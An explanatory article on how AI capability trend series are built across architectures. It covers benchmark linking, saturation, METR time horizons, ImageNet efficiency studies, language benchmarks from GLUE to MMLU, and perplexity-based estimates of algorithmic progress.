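# Building AI capability trends across changes of architecture and training method

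## What a capability series is and how unlike models get onto one scale

A capability series is a set of scores for successive AI systems on one scale, plotted against the systems' release dates. Forecasters draw a line through the points and extend it to estimate when AI systems will reach some ability or whether progress is speeding up. Expert opinion on these questions differs widely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts two well-known pieces from 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which forecasts change at the pace of earlier technologies.

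The same paper compares the best-known capability series with Moore's law and the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip and instruments can measure carbon dioxide directly, but analysts have to estimate an AI system's capability from test results. Different estimation methods can give different trends from the same results.

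### The kinds of system on one line

A capability series that starts in the early 2010s includes at least six kinds of system. Convolutional image classifiers, such as AlexNet (2012), pass small learned filters over a picture and choose one label for it from a fixed list. Text encoders, such as Google's BERT (2018), learn by filling in hidden words in a passage. Researchers then train the encoder further for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

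Plain language models such as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) learn only to predict the next word, so a tester has to word a question to make the answer its likely continuation. Chat-tuned models, which ChatGPT made familiar in late 2022, begin as plain language models and then learn to follow instructions through post-training, which here means further training on example conversations and on people's ratings of answers.

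Reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, trains reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) dates explicit training of this kind to OpenAI's o1, from 2024. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it step by step until the task is complete.

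No ordinary test suits all of these models. An image classifier cannot take a reading test, and GPT-2 could attempt an agent's programming task but would make no progress.

### Why a single test cannot carry a long series

Even for language models, which can at least read the same questions, standard tests, or benchmarks, go out of date quickly. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer distinguishes them, which researchers call saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied 3,765 vision and language benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* and found that a large fraction quickly came close to saturation. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, which tests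 whether models can fix real faults in published software, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the gap that chance could produce. They classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the rise with age was not statistically significant. The index measures only how close the top models are to each other, so a benchmark can also count as saturated when the models all score low because none of them can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model, such as the reasoning model,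 can end it.

Hard tests can fail to distinguish between weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as Ho and colleagues point out. Scores collected by the research group Epoch AI show that a test's useful range can be narrow. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 91% on the competition problems at its high setting and 27% on FrontierMath.

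Anyone drawing a trend line from the models of 2023 to those of 2025 therefore has to switch tests partway and decide how much progress on one test equals a given amount on the next. This step, called linking, puts systems evaluated on different tests on one scale.

### Three ways of linking

One way to put unlike models on one scale is to fix a test and a pass mark, such as the accuracy a famous image classifier reached in its day, and measure how much computation each later model needs in training to reach that mark. Computation has a true zero, and "half as much" means the same thing at any date. The drawback is that the series shows only how much computation developers need to repeat an old achievement.

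This method can also give erratic results. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the pass mark with a narrow band of estimated capability, then looked for successive models that landed in the same band with less training computation. The computation fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the band. They had few models in each band and considered the estimates unreliable.

Another way to put models on one scale is to link tests through the models that took more than one of them. If a model took both an easy test and a hard test, its two scores are evidence of how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Analysts can then place models that took only one of the tests on a common scale. School testing has long used this method, which *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) traces to the 1950s and the development of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates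 test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for models, links dozens of benchmarks on the same principle. The method requires little new testing because analysts can reuse existing scores, but the resulting numbers have no natural unit.

One way to get a unit is to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, anchoring capability in an external scale is the key idea of METR's plot. The method is expensive because every task needs a human time, and a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for people like the ones METR timed.

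### The logistic curve and a worked example

When analysts join tests statistically, they need a rule that connects a model's capability with its score. The usual rule is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The slope is larger when the questions are closer to each other in difficulty, and a larger slope means that scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a smaller range of capability.

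The origin and unit of C are arbitrary, so the analyst has to set them by convention. Ho and colleagues did this by giving one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The shape of a trend depends on the slope a of each test's curve. Suppose three models come out a year apart. On an easy test, model 1 scores 50% and model 2 scores 90%. On a hard test, model 2 scores 10% and model 3 scores 50%. Solving the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a, and for a score of 90% the logarithm is about 2.2. If a = 1 on the easy test, model 2 is about 2.2 units above model 1. The distance from model 2 to model 3 is about 2.2 divided by the slope of the hard test, and we can't work out that slope from these four scores.

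| Slope a of the hard test | Step from model 1 to model 2 | Step from model 2 to model 3 | Apparent trend | Score that model 1 would get on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | steady progress | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | slowdown | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | acceleration | 3.6% |

Every row reproduces the four scores exactly. Only Model 2 took both tests, and one linking model is not enough to determine which row is right.

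A second linking model would settle it in principle. The analyst could give model 1 the hard test, and the last column of the table lists the expected result in each case. On a 100-question test, though, the expected scores are about one, zero and four correct answers, and chance could easily hide the differences. Giving model 3 the easy test instead would require distinguishing scores of 98.8%, 96.4% and 99.9%. Real tests are least reliable near 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in a benchmark can hold the best possible score below 100%, and that guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

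Real data sets include many models with scores on several tests, so researchers can estimate the slopes, whereas the invented example leaves one undetermined. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates changed little when they used a different benchmark to fix the scale. The estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest tests, because hardly any model has done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests.

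More scores would not settle whether the logistic curve is the right one, a question Ballou discusses for school tests. Comparing gains requires an interval scale, on which a step of a given size means the same amount of progress everywhere. An analyst can replace C with any other quantity that always rises when C rises, adjust the curve to match, and get a model that fits the same answers equally well. This keeps the test-takers in the same order but can change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Ho and colleagues refitted their data with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the logistic curve, and the two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well.

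Educational researchers, who also link tests from one school grade to the next, have seen how much this matters. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* built eight scales from the same Colorado pupils' reading results, varying the statistical model, the linking method and the way of estimating ability. Growth slowed in higher grades on all eight scales, but the pattern of growth depended on how much those decisions stretched or compressed the scale.

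The choice of linking questions can also have a large effect on measured progress. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* found that progress in mathematics from grade to grade looked much larger when the tests were linked through questions from the upper grade than through questions from the lower one. Anyone building an AI series faces a similar choice between old tests that new models nearly ace and new tests that old models nearly fail.

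### Four choices behind every series

The makers of a capability series have to choose the tasks, the testing conditions, the models and the curve, whichever linking method they use.

Building a capability series starts with choosing tasks, and the choice matters because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Adding more programming tests would raise Claude models on the common scale even if the models did not change. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their collection of tests leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

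The testing conditions include elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget a tester uses to get a model's best performance. In Epoch AI's records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking and 78% when allowed 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) of thinking before it answered. Its ECI scores in the two settings were 138.1 and 142.5. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new, so the 4.4-point difference between these settings corresponds to most of a doubling.

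People who build a capability series also have to decide which models to include. Many fit their trend line only to frontier models, meaning those that were the best on the chosen scale when they came out. A different scale can give a different list of frontier models, and comparing two models released close together can give absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

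The forecast depends on the curve analysts fit through the points. It may be a straight line, an exponential, or a line with a breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend changes slope. Analysts often transform the scores before fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* instead multiplies two curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The combined curve agrees qualitatively with METR's data, as does a single exponential, so past scores give little help in choosing between them. Their forecasts differ, because in the two-curve model exponential progress ends if new breakthroughs stop.

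### Doubling time, slope and level

Makers of time-horizon series usually report speed as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. It equals the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor, a formula that Ord (2026) applies to feedback loops in AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the tasks that models can do lengthen from one hour to eight hours in twelve months, the growth factor is 8, which is three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a shrinking doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential.

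Doubling is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as hours or units of computation. GPT-5 scores about 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues published and about 150 on the ECI, which applies the same method but numbers the scale differently. A model with half of GPT-5's score on one scale would not have half its score on the other. For such scales, analysts report a slope in points per year, and the size of that slope also depends on how the scale is numbered.

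Epoch AI says that absolute scores and slopes on its index are meaningless by themselves, and that a relative change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The second point does not hold in the example of the three models, where the change in slope came entirely from an assumption about the hard test.

Both kinds of scale can describe the same history. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons. In their fitted formula, each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so linear growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

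A trend line's level, meaning its height on a given date, can change without changing its slope. Suppose task length doubles every six months, and testers then find a better scaffold that doubles the result of every model, old and new. The whole line moves up and reaches each milestone six months earlier, but the doubling time is still six months. If the testers use the better scaffold only for the newest model and leave last year's score as it was, the results show three doublings over the year instead of two, and the doubling time appears to be four months.

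## ImageNet: training efficiency from AlexNet to later image classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. The standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. The competition became so prominent that, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), its results effectively served as a measure of progress in computer vision.

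Accuracy in the ImageNet competition provides only a short trend, because the lowest reported error rate had already fallen to 3.57% by 2015. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown instead held accuracy at AlexNet's level and found that the computation needed to reach it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They estimated that Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

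### Re-running the networks

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The threshold is AlexNet's score in the example code of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The 2012 AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but testing methods varied between papers. Re-running the networks also meant they were all tested in the same way.

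Hernandez and Brown trained most of the 16 networks in their comparison themselves, using public code and its suggested settings. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The frontier models are the six that, when they came out, needed the least computation of any network in the comparison so far.

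| Network | Date | Passes through the training set | Billions of operations per image | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

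GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but matched AlexNet's accuracy after 8 passes through the training data instead of 90. ShuffleNet took 24 passes, with less than a fifth of AlexNet's operations per image. More accurate networks of the period did not set new efficiency records. VGG-11 needed 38% more computation than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, and ResNet-50 needed less than half as much as AlexNet, but GoogLeNet had already done it with less.

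The measured saving depends partly on how the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, is lowered during training. The standard recipe cuts it to a tenth after every 30 passes through the training data. With this schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in the 31st pass, right after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually for every network except AlexNet, which often made the measured saving two to four times larger.

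AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data and gained 0.3 points in the other 28. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the saving in compute would have been 30-fold, but the halving time would have been less than two months longer.

The last point on the line comes from EfficientNet's developers rather than Hernandez and Brown's own runs. The developers told them that the network needed four passes in a run with a shortened warm-up phase. With six passes, the saving would again have been about 30-fold.

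By the dates in the table, the training computation halved about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet, every 23 months from GoogLeNet to MobileNet, and every 13 months from MobileNet to EfficientNet. Each of these rates depends on only one to three new networks, so the series is good evidence of a large overall reduction but weak evidence that the pace changed.

### One test, one mark, one unit

This series needs no linking, because every network is compared by the number of operations it needed to reach the same accuracy on the same test. Operation counts do not depend on chip speed, so Hernandez and Brown could multiply the reduction in operations by hardware gains without double counting.

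The series measures only the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. As a check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the analysis at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%, and found that the compute needed fell tenfold, halving every 17 months. They were surprised at how close this rate was to the one at AlexNet's accuracy. The ResNet-50 rate is based on only two networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1.

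Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a network matched one from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every six months. In the board game Go, it fell eightfold in about a year, although Hernandez and Brown attribute that gain mostly to one research group and treat it separately.

The series also begins with the first network to reach the mark, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed impossible amounts to do as well. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such a first can represent an efficiency gain of a factor of 100 or more, so they think 44 probably underestimates progress in image classification.

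Hernandez and Brown went beyond their data when they combined their series with the growth of the largest training runs. They multiplied the 25-fold saving by 2018 by the 300,000-fold increase in the computation those runs used between 2012 and 2018, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" computation. The product is meaningful only if a saving measured on small networks at a modest accuracy also holds for the largest systems in other fields. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

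### Fitting many accuracy levels at once

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did without a single pass mark. They collected the published accuracy, training computation and training-set size of 124 ImageNet classifiers and fitted one formula to all of them. Their accuracy measure is top-1, which accepts only the network's best guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

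C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is effective computation and D is effective data. The formula counts computation and images as multiples of AlexNet's. It gives about 61% for AlexNet, close to the actual score of about 63%.

The halving time follows from the two slopes in C. Each year adds 0.159 to C, the same increase as multiplying the computation by exp(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the computation needed for a given C halves every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to random resamples of their data and got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

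The formula has one rate of improvement for all years. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few classifiers, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. Their series therefore can't show an acceleration or slowdown.

### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap between their rate and the earlier one. The first is the choice of accuracy threshold. Early methods could reach a low threshold with a little more computation, so improvements in method look small there. They might not reach a high threshold however much computation they used. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and less than a month at 88%.

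These figures support the general point but don't explain the gap. Even at 60%, just below AlexNet's score, the model gives a halving time of less than eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. Errors in the test itself also matter more for scores near the top. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong labels, overlapping categories and duplicate images.

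The other explanation is software, since re-running an old network with modern libraries gives it the benefit of later improvements and shrinks the measured progress. But faster libraries mostly save time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Library speed could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's figures only where they inferred computation from training time and assumed how busy the chips were.

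The two studies also chose different models. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks found by automated architecture search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet-b0. Excluding it makes little difference, because a line that ends at ShuffleNet v2 also has a halving time of about 16 months. The more important difference is that Hernandez and Brown followed the network that needed the least training compute at each date, while Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a trend through published networks built for high accuracy as well as low compute. The two results may not conflict, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

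### Vision transformers and the rule on extra data

Until 2020, almost all the leading networks on ImageNet were convolutional. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images. The transformer is an architecture from language processing that learns which parts of its input are relevant to each other. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats them like words. Little of its design is specific to images, whereas convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

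Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then pretrained them on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images, before the final training on ImageNet. The largest reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy, against 88.5% for the best earlier network, with about a fifth of the chip time for pretraining. At this scale, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to do equally well.

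Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network after pretraining on 9 million images, but better after 90 million. A series that measures the training needed to match AlexNet would miss that gain. Hernandez and Brown's networks had 1.28 million images to learn from and could stop training as soon as they matched AlexNet.

A series of best accuracies needs a rule on whether models may train on extra images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), from 2010 to 2013 the competition's entrants could train only on the images supplied, and afterwards there were separate tracks for supplied and outside data. The original Vision Transformer set a record with outside data, but was less accurate than the best earlier models when trained only on the supplied images.

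Erdil and Besiroglu include the number of training images in their formula for accuracy. The formula multiplies a data factor, σ(D), by a second factor, so accuracy cannot exceed σ(D) however much computation a developer uses. For a 2020 method, they estimate a maximum of about 87% with ImageNet alone and about 91% with 300 million images, which implies that the Vision Transformer's record of 88.55% was possible only with the extra data. They attribute 12% of the improvement from AlexNet to this model to data, and 44% each to computation and better methods. The data estimates are fragile, since about 5% of the refits gave unrealistic values without an added statistical constraint.

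Later work reduced the architecture's need for data. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone with a better recipe and reached 83.1% accuracy. They reached 85.2% when the network also learned from a convolutional network's predictions.

Convolutional networks also gain from extra images. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained a convolutional family called NFNet on roughly 4 billion labelled images. It scored 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as Vision Transformers pretrained with similar compute. The best NFNet result without extra data was 86.8%. A series that began allowing extra data partway through would show a jump of 3.6 points within this one family, which is larger than the gap between the two architectures at similar compute.

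### Standing of the estimates in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI planned to keep a public list of efficiency records but soon stopped updating it. The project's page on a code-sharing site, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), was last changed in June 2020. Forecasters still use OpenAI's efficiency estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, cites their rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Its creators think it more likely than not that such progress will continue for another factor of 10,000.

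Other researchers now doubt that there is a single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with an older type of language network at two levels of performance. The transformers needed about 8 times less computation to reach the lower level and 29 times less to reach the higher one. The saving grew with scale, and the paper argues that much of what looks like steady invention may come from applying a few good ideas with ever more computation. Its experiments were small, and it extrapolates a long way to reach the size of modern systems.

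In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article from Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the fixed-mark method "lines on a graph" and notes that each line usually has only a handful of points. Ho collected estimates for language models whose uncertainty ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho still thinks several-fold yearly savings are plausible, partly because the results from computer vision agree. Ho also suspects that most of the gain in language models comes from better training data. Better data cannot explain the gain in Hernandez and Brown's series, because every network was trained on the same images.

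## Text models: encoders, benchmark scores and next-word prediction

Researchers could track image classifiers for a decade on a single test, ImageNet. Language tests saturated faster, which is a problem for any series that runs from recurrent networks through encoders to large language models. (Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary.) One solution is to move to a harder test each time the old one saturates. Another is to measure how well each model predicts the next word of a text, which both recurrent networks and large language models do.

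### From GLUE to SuperGLUE to MMLU

GLUE, released in 2018, averages a system's scores on nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports GLUE scores of 66.5 for ELMo, a recurrent system, 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT and 80.2 for BERT. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) had published that baseline weeks earlier, using non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples.

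Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks. They kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE and rejected new candidates on which a BERT-based system already did too well. BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. An analyst could use BERT to link the two tests, since it was 7 points behind people on GLUE and 21 points behind on SuperGLUE. But Wang and colleagues picked the tasks partly because BERT did badly on them, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much harder SuperGLUE was for other systems.

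Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE after about 20 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's DeBERTa encoder scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. A combination of DeBERTa models had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says this did not put AI systems ahead of people on every task. In the task scores listed in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), the combined model trails people on five of the eight tasks. It leads overall because it scored 76 on one reading test, MultiRC, where people scored 67. Without MultiRC, people would lead by 93.1 to 92.3.

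*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* also puts people ahead, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean. The reversal comes from including two extra diagnostic tests in the average. On the eight scored tasks alone, the model leads by 89.9 to 89.1, also by geometric mean. The human scores are rough. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human baseline for one task is the majority vote of five crowd workers on 100 questions. The date on which machines passed people on SuperGLUE is therefore approximate.

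MMLU, from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) gives two human scores, 34.5% for crowd workers and about 89.8% for experts. The expert score is an estimate based on the results of top exam candidates, with educated guesses where no results existed. It happens to match the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

GPT-3 already scored above the crowd workers, with 43.9%. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, its Chinchilla 67.6% in March 2022 and Google's U-PaLM 70.7% in October 2022. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the expert estimate in December 2023, with 90.0%. Forecasters had expected slower progress. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists a forecast of 57.1% for June 2022, which Gopher beat six months early. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, which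 Chinchilla beat 15 months early.

### Training on a test and prompting with it

The usual testing method also changed between GLUE and MMLU. GLUE and SuperGLUE come with labelled training examples, which developers used to adjust a system's weights, often training a separate copy for each task. For MMLU, developers of large language models usually left the weights unchanged and put five worked examples in the prompt.

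OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE using the newer method of putting 32 examples of each task in the prompt instead of training the model on the tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8. BERT had scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, and the best system trained on the tasks, Google's T5, had scored 89.0.

GPT-3 scored 3 points above BERT on SuperGLUE but 17 points below T5, so the size and even the direction of the change from earlier models to GPT-3 depend on which model it is compared with. GPT-3 would not count as a frontier model on a chart of record SuperGLUE scores, but it would be far ahead of anything earlier on a chart of prompted scores.

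Scores from trained and prompted models measure different things. Training on thousands of labelled examples teaches a model the answer format and the annotators' conventions as well as the skill, so its score reflects how well it can learn the task. A prompted model has to work out the task from a description and a few examples, so its score reflects how much it can already do and how well the prompt brings that out. On SuperGLUE's word-sense task, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, even after OpenAI tried several phrasings of the prompt. On a task about causes and effects, it scored 92.0%, while fine-tuned BERT scored only 70.6%.

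The human baseline on GLUE was measured under conditions closer to prompting, since people saw only 20 examples. Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on similarly small amounts of data and concluded that learning to classify sentences from so few examples was still hard for neural networks. The record systems that passed the human baseline had used the full training sets.

Later experiments compared encoders and language models under more similar conditions. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) trained ALBERT, an encoder with 223 million parameters, on 32 labelled examples per task and extra unlabelled text. It scored 75.4 on SuperGLUE, more than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The conditions still differed, because this training changed ALBERT's weights, while GPT-3's stayed fixed.

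Samuel (2024) removed that difference in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* by prompting DeBERTa without any further training. Given one example per task, DeBERTa scored 68.4 and the largest GPT-3 scored 68.9. DeBERTa was much weaker at answering factual questions from memory, even compared with a GPT-3 model of similar size. On one set of quiz questions, DeBERTa got 14% right and the similarly sized GPT-3 got 27%.

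The next table compares prompted and trained SuperGLUE scores for the same models. For PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, the prompted scores come from *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) and the trained scores come from *UL2* (2022).

| Model | Prompted | Trained on the tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters | 68.4 (one example) | 89.9 | 21.5 |
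| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 (no examples) | 83.4 | 19.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 78.8 (no examples) | 92.6 | 13.8 |

The measured change from DeBERTa to the largest PaLM depends on whether the models are trained on the tasks or only prompted. The gain is 2.7 points if both are trained and 10.4 points if both are prompted. If each model is scored by the usual method of its time, with DeBERTa trained and PaLM prompted, the field appears to have lost 11.1 points.

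None of these figures is the true size of the step between DeBERTa and PaLM. The trained scores are so close to the human baseline that they leave little room for a gain, and PaLM's are its best results on development data, which makes it look better. The prompted comparison depends on a technique that Samuel published four years after DeBERTa came out, but it applies roughly the same rule to both models, which a series of published records does not.

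MMLU results have a similar problem. *Scaling Language Models* lists GPT-3's score of 43.9% from prompting alongside 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets other than MMLU.

### Next-word prediction as a common scale

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads a passage from the beginning and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is then

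perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. The measure needs no questions or human baseline, and researchers have reported it on the same few texts for many years.

BERT-type encoders do not fit naturally on this scale. Perplexity requires the probability of each word given only the words before it, but encoders use the words on both sides of a gap and, as Samuel explains, do not learn to estimate that probability. Researchers can hide each word in turn and add up the encoder's log-probabilities, but the total does not give an ordinary probability of the text.

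Samuel gives an extreme case in which DeBERTa splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, each almost certain given the other eight. This method makes the word about ten million times as likely as "super". A perplexity series therefore leaves out the encoders that led the language-understanding tests from 2018 to 2020 and goes straight from recurrent networks to models such as GPT-2.

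Perplexity also cannot show most of the gains from post-training, because a model that has learned to follow instructions or reason at length does not necessarily predict encyclopedia text any better.

### A halving time of about eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity to extend the ImageNet efficiency work to text. The researchers collected results for more than 400 models on three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had a known perplexity, date, number of parameters and training-set size. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate.

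The fitted formula extends a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

L = A × N^(−0.068) × exp(−0.004t) + B × D^(−0.040) × exp(−0.036t)

Here L is the logarithm of perplexity, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. A and B differ between the three texts. The exponential terms represent better methods, which lower the error even if N and D stay the same.

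The halving time follows from the exponents, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classifiers. A year of progress lowers the first term as much as multiplying N by exp(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, and the second as much as multiplying D by exp(0.036/0.040), or 2.46. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a year of better methods is equivalent to multiplying computation by about 2.6. At that rate, the computation needed for a given perplexity halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of the data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Only the combined rate is statistically significant. The split between the two terms is unreliable, because in refits where one term accounts for more of the progress, the other accounts for less.

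Ho and colleagues compared how well about 90 versions of the model predicted held-out results. Pooling the ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also estimated halving times at fixed performance levels, as in the ImageNet study, and got 5.9 months at GPT-2's level and 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia.

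A range like this gives very different forecasts when compounded over many years. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, and called this extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows a saving that large. Over the same nine years, the ends of the 4.5-to-14.3-month interval give savings of about 17 million-fold and 190-fold.

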